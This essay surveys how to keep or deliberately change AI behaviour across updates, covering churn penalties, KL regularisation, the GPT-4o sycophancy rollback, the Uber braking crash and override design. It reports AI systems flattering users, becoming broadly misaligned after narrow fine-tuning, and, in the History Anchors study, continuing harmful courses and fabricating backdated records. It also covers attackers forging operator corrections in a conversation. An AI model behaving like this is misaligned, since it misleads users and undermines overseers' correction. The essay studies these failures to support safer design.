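Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy from 90% to 92%. Behind that gain, 6% of cases go from wrong to right and 4% go from right to wrong:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
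|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 86% | 4% | 90% |
| Old model wrong | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| Total | 92% | 8% | 100% |

The 4% are negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The update is an improvement for someone who asks something new every time. But people and software tend to repeat requests that worked before, and 4 in every 90 of those now fail. If a company's program relies on ten kinds of request that all worked with the old model, and each fails independently at this rate, there is a 37% chance that the update breaks at least one.

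In its design guidelines, Microsoft tells developers to "limit disruptive changes" when they update a system's behaviour, and to inform users when it gains or changes capabilities. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) counts some changes as harmful even when both versions give wrong answers, because a user may have learned to work around the old mistake and a new one makes that knowledge useless.

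Flips also make it harder to tell whether an update is an improvement. In the example, six of every ten flips are gains, so engineers would have to check about 270 flips to have a 95% chance of confirming that the new model is better. If the new model had corrected 2% of cases and broken none, they would need to check only about ten.

Negative flips, where a new model gets wrong what the old one got right, occur even when the method stays the same. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. Retraining changes which inputs a model gets wrong, so a developer who wants to keep particular behaviour has to train for it.

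### Penalising disagreement with the old model

The simplest target is churn, the share of cases on which two versions give different predictions. *Launch and Iterate*, by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016), gives a method for reducing it in classifiers that answer yes (+1) or no (−1). It changes the labels on which the new model trains:

- Where the old model was right, the new label is a mixture of the true label and the old model's score. If the true label is +1 and the old score was 0.4, an equal mixture gives 0.7.
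- Where the old model was wrong, the label keeps its correct sign but shrinks, for example from +1 to +0.5. The new model still learns the correction, but with less force.

Cormier and colleagues also prepare the first version for future updates. Before launch, they train 30 models in a row, each on a random part of the data, and each trained to stay close to the previous model. This makes the model they launch less sensitive to the kind of data change they expect later.

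For models that give probabilities, *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (2021) sets a limit on the average divergence between the old model's output and the new one's, and minimises errors within that limit. A penalty with a suitable weight can enforce the same limit. Let *g* be the old model's probabilities, *h* the new model's, and *y* the correct answer. If KL divergence measures churn, the training loss for one case is

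$$-\log h(y) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g \,\|\, h)$$

Apart from a constant, the penalised loss equals (1 + λ) times the ordinary loss for a blended target, in which the correct answer has weight 1 and the old model's probabilities have weight λ. Training one model to match another's probabilities is called distillation. With λ = 1, if the old model gave the correct answer a probability of 70%, the new model's target is 85%. If the old model gave it only 20%, the target is 60%, so the penalty preserves part of the old model's error.

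The main weakness of penalising churn is that a correction adds as much to churn as a new error does. In the opening example, churn is at least 10%, but only the negative flips, at 4%, are unwelcome. A two-point gain in accuracy requires churn of at least 2%, so any limit below that would rule out the gain.

### Protecting what the old model got right

Yan and colleagues wanted a new model to copy the old one only where the old one was right. They first gave extra weight in the ordinary loss to the training cases the old model got right. This cut negative flips only slightly, from 6.44% to 5.72%, on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images, and raised them from 7.77% to 11.07% on iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photographs.

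Their better method, focal distillation, adds this penalty for each training case:

$$\big[\alpha + \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}(\text{old model right})\big]\; d(\text{new output}, \text{old output})$$

The term in bold is 1 when the old model was right and 0 otherwise. Every case therefore has a weight of α for staying close to the old model, plus β if the old model got it right. Setting β to zero gives ordinary distillation.

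| Training method, on ImageNet | New model's error rate | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Extra weight on cases the old model got right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Combining many models | 25.98% | 1.70% |

Focal distillation removed nearly two-thirds of the flips. But in this test the old and new models had the same design, and the old one's error rate was 30.24%. Keeping the old model would have produced slightly fewer errors and no flips. The test shows that the method reduces the random new errors that retraining introduces, which is useful when a company must retrain regularly, but not how much of a real improvement it preserves. The method in the last row combines the outputs of many separately trained models, which together have about 16 times as many parameters. Yan and colleagues treat it as a target because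 it requires too much computation for most large systems.

A developer can also cap negative flips instead of penalising them. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies a cap to a model that learns to decline questions it can't answer. The updated model can only give its original answer or abstain, so the update can't introduce a new wrong answer. It can still decline a question that it used to answer correctly. The method therefore uses a separate set of images to choose a threshold for abstaining that keeps the loss of correct answers within a set limit.

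### Compatibility training for language models

Companies often adapt a general language model to a task by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. When the underlying model changes, they have to train a new adapter. Echterhoff and colleagues, most of them at Apple, found that this update can produce many negative flips (errors on inputs the old version handled correctly), even when the task and training procedure stay the same.

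MUSCLE adds another round of training:

1. Train a task adapter for the new model in the usual way.
2. Make a copy of it, the compatibility adapter, and continue training the copy on the same task data.
3. For each token, check whether the copy currently predicts the correct one.
4. If it does, pull its probabilities towards those of the new task model. If it doesn't, pull them towards those of the old one.

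The finished system doesn't need the old model at run time. The table shows results for multiple-choice language understanding (HellaSwag) and school mathematics (GSM8K):

| Update and task | Accuracy of old model | Ordinary update | With MUSCLE | Negative flips, ordinary update | With MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2, language | 72.7% | 72.9% | 79.5% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, language | 69.8% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
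| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, mathematics | 30.0% | 48.2% | 50.7% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, mathematics | 3.4% | 30.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The ordinary update to Llama 2 raised accuracy by less than 0.2 points and turned one case in ten from right to wrong. MUSCLE cut these flips by about 40%, but it also reduced total errors by 24%, and a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to flip. To adjust for this, Yan and colleagues' method divides the flip rate by the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated, which is the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate. By this measure, MUSCLE's improvement is about 21%. The rest comes from higher accuracy, which may be partly due to the extra training as well as to the old model.

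The last row shows the limit of the approach. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the mathematics problems, so it had almost nothing worth preserving, and pulling the new model towards it lowered accuracy by three points. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that their method could pass on an old model's biases. They didn't test for this, but biases could easily carry over because the method copies the old model wherever the new one is wrong.

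### Finding the cases an update will break

Training against flips requires access to the model, which many businesses don't have. They can only accept the provider's update, delay it, or keep the old version for some requests.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signs that would identify the requests an update might break. They studied five updates within four families of open models, all of 7 to 9 billion parameters. No sign worked best for every task and update. One candidate was the KL divergence between the old and new versions on a given request, because a large change might signal a broken answer. It helped most often on harder mathematics and on programming. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence was the best guide.

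The new model's confidence was much less useful for identifying flips under realistic conditions. When Sheng and Lu looked only at questions the old model had answered correctly, ranking by the new model's confidence placed flips above other cases 82% to 85% of the time on one multiple-choice test, compared with 50% for guessing. A deployed system usually doesn't know which old answers were correct, and without that information the figure fell to between 59% and 63%.

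Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the clearest success, a programming test with a Gemma update, this repaired 29.4% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. But that test had only 10 to 17 flips per update, so 29.4% is about five programs. They also chose the warning sign after seeing the results. Sending requests back can also lose answers that only the new model gets right. A business that tries this should therefore choose its warning sign on one set of requests and measure the net gain on another.

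*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined what happens when a newer model replaces an older one in software that judges relevance. The rate at which new versions lost old abilities declined over the Gemini Flash series from 3.5 to 3.8, which Google released between May and September 2026. Developers also move to older models, since these often become cheaper. The losses from downgrading differ from those of upgrading, so each direction needs its own test.

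### Holding a fine-tuned model near its reference

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, can change behaviour far outside that task. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained on something narrow, such as insecure code, begins giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The update should preserve the original model's safe behaviour on those questions.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents emergent misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security, then asked it general questions. The penalty, with a weight of 0.1, increased the training loss when the model's probabilities on the training data moved away from their original values. When the training data was bad medical advice,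 the share of harmful answers to general questions was 19.75% without the penalty and 1.58% with it. Across the four subjects, the penalty reduced harmful answers by between 90% and 92%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and another language model judged the answers.

They also measured what the penalty did to harmless learning:

| Task | Before training | Ordinary training | With the KL penalty |
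|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra with the usual symbols | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| Algebra with the symbols' meanings swapped | 0–1% | 30.0–37.7% | 0–1% |
| Reading questions in Faroese | 0% | 41.6% | 44.6% |
| School mathematics, by reinforcement learning | 66.3% | 90.7% | 87.7% |

The penalty completely prevented the model from learning the swapped algebra, where a plus sign might mean division. It did not hinder learning in Faroese, a language that the model had probably seen little of. Kaczér and colleagues conclude that the penalty inhibits learning when a task requires behaviour very different from the original model's, but they leave open how often real tasks require this.

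The penalty weight alone doesn't explain why the model learned nothing. Suppose the original model gives the newly correct token a probability of one in 1,000. If the ordinary loss and the penalty are both averages over the same tokens, then at a weight of 0.1 the combined loss is lowest when that token has a probability of 91% or 97%, depending on the direction of the KL divergence. The failure must come from something outside the formula, such as a difference in how the code scales the two terms, or training that got stuck near its starting point. Developers who copy the weight of 0.1 should therefore first test it on a task that requires a large, legitimate change.

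A more selective method did better overall. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in examples amounting to 5% of the training data, choosing harmless answers to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than misaligned models did. This cut harmful answers to general questions by about 94% on average and did not stop the model from learning the swapped algebra, though the model gave more incoherent answers than with the KL penalty. The examples reinforce the particular behaviour to be kept, whereas the penalty discourages every change on the training data. The penalty's protection can also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues cite work in which misalignment spread after a little further training without it.

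#### Does staying close prevent forgetting?

A developer who penalises KL divergence on a new task hopes this will also protect abilities the task doesn't exercise. *RL's Razor* (2025) supports this. Across several training methods, the amount a model forgot closely followed its KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reports an *R*² of 0.96 for this relationship, meaning divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting.

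*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a much weaker link between divergence and forgetting in its experiments with language models than *RL's Razor* did. The correlation was 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Differences in the tests may partly explain this, because the strongest evidence in *RL's Razor* came from small synthetic tasks, while *Retaining by Doing* estimated divergence from only 100 examples. Neither result shows what happens in the largest models. A low divergence is a reasonable sign that an update has changed little, but developers still have to test the old abilities that matter, because an average can hide a rare and serious change.

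### Confining updates to a certified region

A large enough reward can outweigh any of these penalties. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses a hard limit instead. Before an update begins, the method calculates a region of parameter values in which every policy is safe on the old task, and training must stay within that region.

The method has three steps:

1. List every situation in which some action could lead straight to an unsafe state, and mark which actions are safe there.
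2. Starting from a safe policy, find how far each parameter can move in either direction before safety is no longer certain. Together these ranges form a box around the old parameters.
3. Train on the new task. After each training step, move any parameter that has left the box back to its edge.

To certify the box, Anisimov and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the total probability that any policy inside it gives to safe actions. This bound must exceed *M*/(1 + *M*), where *M* is the largest number of safe actions in any listed situation. For example, if three of four actions are safe, the threshold is 75%. When the safe actions share more than 75%, at least one of them has more than 25% and the unsafe action has less than 25%, so the most probable action must be safe.

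They tested the method on two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent has to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice, and the update moves the holes. The comparison included elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old task. These are averages over ten training runs:

| Training on the new lake | Safe episodes on the old lake | Success on the new lake |
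|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10% | 100% |
| EWC penalty | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

In the second world, the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. SafeAdapt again kept every critical choice on the old task safe and matched unrestricted training on the new task. But the agent's reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with unrestricted training. On the largest lake, with 64 squares, SafeAdapt did slightly worse on the new task than unrestricted training.

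The guarantee requires a finite list of situations and actions, a correct label for each unsafe action, at least one safe action in every situation, and an old policy that already passes the test by some margin. The agent must also always take its most probable action. If it chose at random according to its probabilities, a policy that just passed the 75% threshold could act unsafely almost a quarter of the time. The certificate covers only the old task, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid holes in new places.

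No one can list every situation a chatbot might face, and the bounds loosen as networks get deeper, which shrinks the box. For now, the method suits small controllers with a well-defined set of forbidden actions. Its most useful lesson for larger systems is to specify what must not change and leave the rest free. The method interfered so little with learning the new lake because it did this.

### Two abrupt changes to GPT-4o

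In late April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI said afterwards that its standard tests had looked good and that a small trial had suggested users liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI thought that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal holding sycophancy in check.

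Counting negative flips, where a correct answer becomes incorrect, would probably have missed this shift, because excessive praise for a bad business plan can't be marked against an answer key. Comparing how often each version endorsed users' false claims or poor ideas could have caught it. A KL penalty towards the previous version might have reduced the shift, but it would also have limited the intended improvements. A gradual release would have exposed fewer people while complaints came in, provided that OpenAI looked beyond approval ratings, since the users in the trial had liked the update.

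The second change came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu of models. Many users objected, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* suggests that GPT-4o was difficult to drop because users had become attached to mannerisms that are hard to describe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future removal. In January 2026, the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT about two weeks later, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

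Even a strong change penalty on GPT-5 would have been a poor solution here, because it would have held a more capable model to its predecessor's style for everyone, including people who preferred the new style. Advance notice and a period with both models available would have let people who depended on GPT-4o adjust at their own pace.

### When old behaviour outlives its purpose

Forethought, a research organisation, worries about the opposite problem, that behaviour chosen for today's models will persist in much more capable ones that it doesn't suit. Companies set out how their models should behave in documents often called model specs. OpenAI describes its spec as looking no more than three months ahead, but Forethought argues that the resulting behaviour could last much longer, for four reasons:

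- New models train on text that older ones wrote, and on what people say about them online.
- Changing a spec means reopening agreements among many teams and replacing behaviour that billions of conversations have tested.
- Users get used to a model's habits, and developers write software that relies on them. If models have always refused certain requests, for example, a program that uses them may have no filter of its own.
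- Once the public expects a behaviour, such as political impartiality, a company that drops it may face protests or lose customers.

A change penalty adds a deliberate source of persistence to these accidental ones. If each release closes only a quarter of the remaining gap between the old behaviour and what the situation now requires, almost a third of the original gap is left after four releases. The swapped algebra shows that the effect can be much stronger, at least in a small model.

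Parts of this argument have good replies, some of which Forethought raises itself. Companies select most model-written training data because it solves problems, so it might carry few values. Forethought answers that in experiments, models have picked up a teacher model's intentions even after researchers removed every example of the teacher acting on them. It accepts that developers can usually train away a narrow, visible habit, but expects broad attitudes to be harder to remove. User reliance also limits change only in existing uses, and the most important uses of AI may not exist yet.

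Capable AI systems might also help rewrite the specs quickly. Forethought doubts this would solve the problem, because judging whether a spec has improved is harder than judging whether a program runs, and a misaligned system could use the task to protect its own aims.

Persistence can also be valuable. If people expect a widely used model to be impartial, it is harder for a company or government to turn it to its own ends. Forethought's main example of a behaviour that may need to change is corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept human correction. Forethought suggests that future models might do better with less of it, but acknowledges that this is disputed. Anyone who disagrees would want a strong penalty on that change, so persistence has to be judged one behaviour at a time.

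Forethought advises preparing for changes before they become urgent. A company can write an alternative spec, build the training data and tests for it, and try it in a limited release while the current model stays in service. The same preparation makes a change penalty less risky. For each behaviour the penalty protects, the developer can record the reason for protecting it, set a review date, and test in advance whether training without that protection produces the alternative behaviour.

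## When the system must change quickly

A company can plan a chatbot's replacement months ahead, but a driving system that detects a pedestrian in its lane may have about a second to react. A penalty on changing course then works against the people it should protect. Continuing as before is also dangerous just after an operator has corrected the system, or when its behaviour was harmful from the start.

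### A braking limit in a fatal crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's automated braking could not exceed 7 m/s² or build up faster than 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the system held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms.

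The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman. The system had recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds earlier but suppressed braking for one second. By then, the permitted braking could not prevent the collision. The design didn't allow hard braking just to make a crash less severe, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

The limit on how quickly braking could build up would have mattered even without the delay. At 5 m/s³, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 7 m/s², but only 1.2 seconds remained. In that time, it would have lost about 3.6 m/s (8 mph). Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit, the car would have lost about 7.2 m/s (16 mph) in the same time.

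The NTSB blamed the crash mainly on the operator, who was looking at her phone, not on these limits. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. The tracking system also needed more continuity, unlike the braking system, which needed less. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded the record of her movements at each change. Uber reran the crash in simulation with newer software, which keeps that record and can predict that a pedestrian will cross outside a crosswalk. The simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

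Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no rise in false alarms. This is limited evidence, because by then Uber was testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, compared with up to 45 mph before the crash.

### Checking in advance whether the system can keep up

A system that changes slowly can compensate by becoming cautious earlier. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a rule for deciding when:

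$$\text{feasibility ratio} = \frac{\text{forecast change in conditions}}{\text{calibrated recovery capacity}}$$

One network summarises recent conditions as a list of numbers, and another forecasts what that list will be a short time later. The distance between the current and forecast lists is the forecast change. The designer calibrates the recovery capacity by collecting the changes in training after which the system's rate of safety violations stayed tolerably low, and taking a high percentile of their sizes.

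When the ratio exceeds 1, an action filter becomes stricter. Suppose the filter normally permits actions with an estimated risk of up to 0.5, and lowers that limit by 0.4 for each unit the ratio rises above 1. At a ratio of 1.5, the limit is 0.3, so the filter blocks an action with a risk of 0.4 that it would usually allow. The system then takes the permitted action with the lowest risk, or a conservative fallback if no action is permitted. A ratio above 1 can also change what the system learns, by reducing the reward for risky actions.

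Tomashevskiy tested both uses in a simulation of a car merging into traffic. The density, speed and aggressiveness of the other cars changed at random, with a 50% chance of a switch at every step. The table gives the share of steps with a safety violation, averaged over ten random seeds, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Method | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch |
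|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.9% ± 0.7 | 8.4% ± 0.4 | 7.0% ± 0.5 |
| Reduced reward only | 5.6% ± 2.2 | 4.2% ± 2.7 | 6.0% ± 0.5 |
| Stricter filter only | 5.1% ± 1.2 | 3.4% ± 1.7 | 3.1% ± 0.6 |
| Both | 4.4% ± 1.0 | 5.4% ± 1.0 | 4.0% ± 0.3 |

The combined method did best in the first column, but its interval there overlaps the filter's, and the filter alone did better in the other two. The first column also provides little evidence about recovery from a sudden change, because switches occur every two steps on average, so the 1,000 steps after one switch contain about 500 more. Without a safety mechanism, violations were equally common soon after a switch and long after it.

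The random switches also make forecasting difficult, because the timing of the next switch can't be predicted from past traffic. The test didn't include an equally strict filter that was always on, which might have done as well. It also didn't measure how well the car drove, so some of the safety may have come from excessive caution.

The ratio of required change to recovery capacity is still useful for a system with a change penalty, provided the designer measures capacity with the penalty switched on. For example, a rate limit of 2 units per step and five steps' warning give a capacity of 10 units. If the forecast requires a change of 15 units, the ratio is 1.5, and the system should start adjusting early or move to a safer state before the change arrives.

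### Conversations that cling to outdated context

Language models can get stuck repeating earlier behaviour even without a change penalty. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that agents treat their own earlier responses as examples to imitate, and that a longer history strengthens this effect even when the current situation is identical. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models stick to earlier reasoning about as strongly when it was bad as when it was good. A change penalty on such a model adds to this existing inertia.

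Liao (2025), in *Overcoming State Inertia*, gives the example of a user who says "I love spicy food" and, ten turns later, reports a stomach ache. The model should now stop recommending curry. Liao blames part of the problem on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that shows a model pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, while a KL penalty holds it near a reference model. The penalty usually has the same weight at every turn. Liao makes it depend on how far turn *t* lies behind the latest turn, *T*:

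$$\beta(t) = \beta_0\left[\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,e^{-(T-t)/\tau}\right]$$

With α = 0.2 and τ = 8, the weight is β<sub>0</sub> at the latest turn, 0.49β<sub>0</sub> eight turns back and 0.24β<sub>0</sub> 24 turns back. It is highest at the latest turn to keep the language fluent, and lower for older turns so that the model doesn't pick up the reference model's reliance on them. The weight is used in training and doesn't cap how far a reply can move.

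Liao also changes the finished model so that older turns receive less attention. In the standard setting, a turn from 16 turns ago gets about 37% of the weight it would otherwise have relative to the current turn. The system prompt, which contains the developer's safety instructions, is exempt.

The next table shows results for Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model. Another model compared the replies with those of the unmodified version, and a score of 50% would be an even match. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

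| Method | Comparisons won | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | 21.7 |
| DPO with a constant weight | 44.6% | 52.5 |
| Time-varying weight only | 48.0% | 31.7 |
| Fading attention only | 47.7% | 21.8 |
| Both, with a fixed rate of fading | 54.9% | 25.4 |
| Both, with the rate adjusted to each message | 59.0% | 25.4 |

The time-varying penalty did much less damage than the constant one, but it beat the unmodified model only when combined with fading attention. The unmodified model won only 44.1% of comparisons when instructed to prioritise the latest message.

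The adjustable version fades old turns faster when the latest message resembles an earlier one, because a correction often repeats the words it corrects. But a refinement often does too, so if a user who asked for Italian food adds that they would like pasta, the model may suppress the earlier request instead of combining the two. Liao also reports occasional "ping-pong" instability, in which the model swings back and forth when the context is ambiguous. Making a model quicker to update therefore brings back some of the abruptness that a change penalty is meant to prevent.

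### When the record itself is harmful

In *History Anchors*, Alberto Rodríguez Salgado wrote 100 scenarios to test what a model does when the past is a bad guide. The scenarios cover ten fields, including healthcare, finance and research. In each, the model sees a record of three harmful actions and chooses what to do next from four options. Two are safe, such as reporting the problem or pausing for a review. The other two continue the harmful course or make it worse.

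Under a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action. When the instruction also asked them to stay consistent with the record of earlier actions, they chose one in 91% to 98% of scenarios. The request alone was not enough to cause this, since none of the 17 models tested chose an unsafe action more than 8% of the time when all three earlier actions were safe.

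Models differed in how many harmful earlier steps it took to make them choose unsafe actions. When the instruction asked for consistency, one harmful step among the three raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate of unsafe choices from 4% to 100%. Sonnet 4.6 reached 44% with one harmful step and 98% with two, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below with one and reached 76% with two. Smaller models from Anthropic and OpenAI mostly resisted. Some other models chose unsafe actions even without the request for consistency. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 48% of scenarios under the neutral instruction.

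The models often escalated the earlier behaviour rather than just continuing it. In one scenario, a student has been discarding inconvenient survey responses, and an adviser asks for the raw data. Thirteen models chose an unsafe action when asked to be consistent, and nine of them chose to fabricate a backdated document to justify the exclusions. They seem to have continued the trend in the record rather than repeated its last step. A penalty on second differences has a similar weakness, because it is zero when behaviour escalates at a constant rate.

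The value of consistency therefore depends on whether the behaviour it preserves is good. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) reports a related result for agents that answer questions by searching for evidence. The similarity of an agent's internal states across repeated runs predicted how much its behaviour would vary, but not whether its answers were right. Prompting the agent to commit to a course reduced variation by 28% compared with adding filler text of the same length, but did not improve accuracy.

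*History Anchors*, however, tested an instruction rather than a numerical penalty. A penalty has a known weight, and a large enough task cost can outweigh it. If continuing a fraud has a task cost of 10, stopping has a task cost of 0, and the change penalty is 3, the system stops. But if the task cost doesn't capture the harm and both options appear equal, any positive penalty favours continuing the fraud. A direct test would drop the request for consistency, subtract a penalty from a model's score for each option that departs from the record, and find the weight at which safe choices start to disappear.

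The exact percentages are also uncertain. Each model made one choice per scenario, with extended reasoning switched off, and nobody carried out the chosen actions. One person wrote the scenarios and judged which options were harmful. A later part of the experiment appears to repeat the main condition, but Opus 4.7 chose unsafe actions about 70% of the time there, compared with 91% in the main condition. The effect is too large to be noise, but its size may vary a good deal between runs. The paper does not test any remedies.

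### Where to relax the penalty

#### Moving to a safe fallback

The simplest exemption removes the penalty from any move to a safe fallback. If continuing has a loss of 5, stopping has a loss of 3, and switching adds a penalty of 3, the system stops only when the penalty is waived.

The designer has to choose and test the fallback in advance. *Idea Safe Fallback Regulations for Widely Deployed AI*, a forum post, proposes that AI providers prepare a weaker but more trustworthy model, or a system without AI, for each important use. In its example, a provider receives credible reports that copies of its newest model are working together to launch a cyberattack, so it sends its customers' cybersecurity work to the previous model and the customers add human experts. The author is not confident in the ideas and leaves hard questions open, including when it is safe to switch back and how much downtime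 each service can tolerate, since a few seconds without control could be catastrophic for a car but trivial for a tutoring service.

Handing over to a person is another common fallback, but models differ widely in when they do it. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that the implicit thresholds for escalating a decision differed by 38 percentage points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. Extended reasoning, combined with a description of the costs, brought the decisions close to optimal, though the tests covered only yes-or-no predictions. If every change except handing over carries a penalty, a system may send people far more cases than they can review. A small penalty for handing over that reflects the person's time would discourage this, with an exception for emergencies.

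#### Braking quickly and releasing slowly

An asymmetric penalty is smaller for a change towards safety than for a change away from it. In one example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s when a pedestrian appears 30 metres ahead. The car can brake at up to 8 m/s², and its controller adjusts the braking every 0.1 seconds. The controller uses a squared penalty with weight λ and plans one step ahead, so each update closes 1/(1 + λ) of the gap between present and required braking.

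With λ = 9, the braking after successive updates is 0.8, 1.5 and 2.2 m/s². With λ = 0.25, it is 6.4, 7.7 and 7.9. The last two columns show what happens if a faulty sensor reports an obstacle for 0.3 seconds on an empty road:

| λ for braking harder | λ for easing off | Distance needed to stop | Outcome for the pedestrian | Peak braking after the false signal | Speed lost to the false signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
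| 0 | 0 | 25.0 m | Car stops 5.0 m short | 8.0 m/s² | 2.4 m/s |
| 9 | 9 | 39.6 m | Car hits at 11.8 m/s | 2.2 m/s² | 2.4 m/s |
| 0.25 | 9 | 25.5 m | Car stops 4.5 m short | 7.9 m/s² | 9.3 m/s |
| 0.25 | 1 | 25.5 m | Car stops 4.5 m short | 7.9 m/s² | 3.0 m/s |

With the symmetric penalty, the car brakes only gently on a false alarm, but it collides at about 43 km/h when the hazard is real. Lowering the penalty on braking prevents the collision. But if releasing the brakes is still heavily penalised, a false signal lasting 0.3 seconds cuts the car's speed by almost half, which could cause a rear-end crash. The settings in the last row avoid most of this by letting the car release the brakes fairly quickly. A separate, stricter limit can then control how fast it accelerates back to its original speed.

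An asymmetric penalty is less effective in a system that plans ahead. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each unit of extra braking and 9 for each unit of release. Braking by 8 units and then fully releasing gives a total penalty of 8 + 72 = 80, the same as under a symmetric penalty of 5 per unit. The total depends on the sum of the two rates, not on how that sum is divided between them. A policy trained to minimise the total may therefore avoid braking almost as much as it would under the symmetric penalty, because the total includes the later penalty for release. The designer can avoid this by applying the asymmetric penalty at run time, in a rule that looks only one step ahead.

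#### Resetting the baseline and overriding the system

A correction lasts only if the baseline changes too. Suppose an operator changes an output from 0 to 10, and the system would also choose 10 without the penalty. If the baseline is still 0 and the penalty weight λ is 3, the system's next output is 2.5, which undoes three-quarters of the correction. If the baseline is reset to 10, the output stays at 10.

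The reset should replace only the baseline that the penalty uses for comparison. The system should keep its evidence about the situation and its log of past actions, because the Uber car showed that discarding a history when a label changes can be dangerous. For a language agent, the designer can keep harmful steps in the log for investigators but exclude them from the baseline.

An operator's stop command should bypass the objective. If the system instead earns a reward of 10 for obeying the command and incurs a penalty of 12 for switching behaviour, it scores higher by carrying on. The command also has to bypass any filter that smooths the output, unless stopping at once is dangerous. In that case, the command should trigger a tested shutdown sequence, such as pulling over or reducing a drug dose in stages.

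### What an attacker or a faulty sensor can do

Every exemption creates a way to make the system change abruptly, so a designer has to consider what happens when the trigger is false:

| Exemption | What a false trigger can do | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Free move to a fallback | Stop a service repeatedly, or force it onto a weaker model with the same flaw | Test the fallback against the same attacks, and alert a person after repeated triggers |
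| Cheap braking | Make a car brake hard in front of other traffic | Compare independent sensors while braking, and release promptly if they disagree |
| Baseline reset | Make a harmful course the new normal, all at once or through drift | Accept resets only through an authenticated channel, and keep a fixed reference for comparison |
| Operator override | Let a thief with stolen credentials control the system | Let one person stop it, but require two to restart it or change its course |

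When a first response is easy to undo, the system should usually respond first and confirm the signal afterwards. Confirming first, as Uber's system did, guards against false alarms but delays the response. In the braking example, the car has 30 metres and needs 25 to stop, even without a penalty. If it waits 0.3 seconds before braking, it travels 6 metres and then hits the pedestrian at 4 m/s. If it waits a full second, it hits them at 15.5 m/s. If it brakes while it checks, a false alarm that clears within 0.3 seconds slows it by only 2.4 m/s. A software agent can do the same by pausing a deletion while it checks whether the warning is real.

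Resets need stricter protection than stops because their effects last. An attacker who can write to an agent's conversation could present safety rules as outdated or invent a correction from the operator. Liao's exemption for the system prompt addresses part of this problem, since the text of the conversation cannot make those instructions fade, but it protects only what the developer put in the system prompt. The signal that confirms a reset should come from outside the conversation, and the agent shouldn't be able to produce it. If the system uses a record of past actions as its baseline, that record needs the same protection, because a forged history would pull the system towards whatever behaviour the forger chose.

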